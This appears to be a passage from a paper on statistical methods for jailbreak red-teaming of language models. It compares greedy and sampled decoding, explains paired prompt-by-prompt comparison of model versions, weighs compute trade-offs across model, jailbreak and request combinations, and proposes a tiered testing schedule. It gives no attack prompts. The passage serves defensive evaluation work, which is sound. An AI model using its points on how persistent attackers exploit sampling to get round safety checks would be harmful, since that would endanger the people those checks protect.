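Comparing two model versions prompt by prompt can reveal a difference that their overall rates leave unclear. Suppose the old version gives harmful responses to 20 of 200 prompts and the new version to 29. The intervals for the two rates, 6.6% to 14.9% and 10.3% to 20.0%, overlap so much that the difference could look like chance. But if 12 prompts changed from safe to harmful and only three changed the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 3.5% of the time. Sampling would make this comparison less sensitive, because many responses would change from safe to harmful or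 back even if the model had stayed the same.

The tester should still run the old version twice to find out how many labels change because of rounding differences or an inconsistent judge. The comparison also covers only greedy responses. A change that raises p from 1% to 20% on many prompts would greatly help a persistent attacker but could leave every greedy response the same.

Tests that need less computation per combination of model, jailbreak and request can also cover more combinations. Shukla and colleagues tested about 11.8 million. With 20 responses per combination, the same computation would have covered only about 590,000 and could have missed a jailbreak that works well on only one model. Sampling one response per prompt would give the same coverage as greedy decoding, and the results would be nearly as easy to check if the seed were fixed and the responses saved.

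A harmful response in a test that takes little compute is good evidence of a weakness if a person confirms that the response is harmful. Finding no harmful responses is weaker evidence of safety, especially when the output length limit is low. Developers could therefore run the greedy test after every change, the sampled test with complete responses before each release, and hundreds of attempts per prompt only for the requests where a single success would do the most damage.
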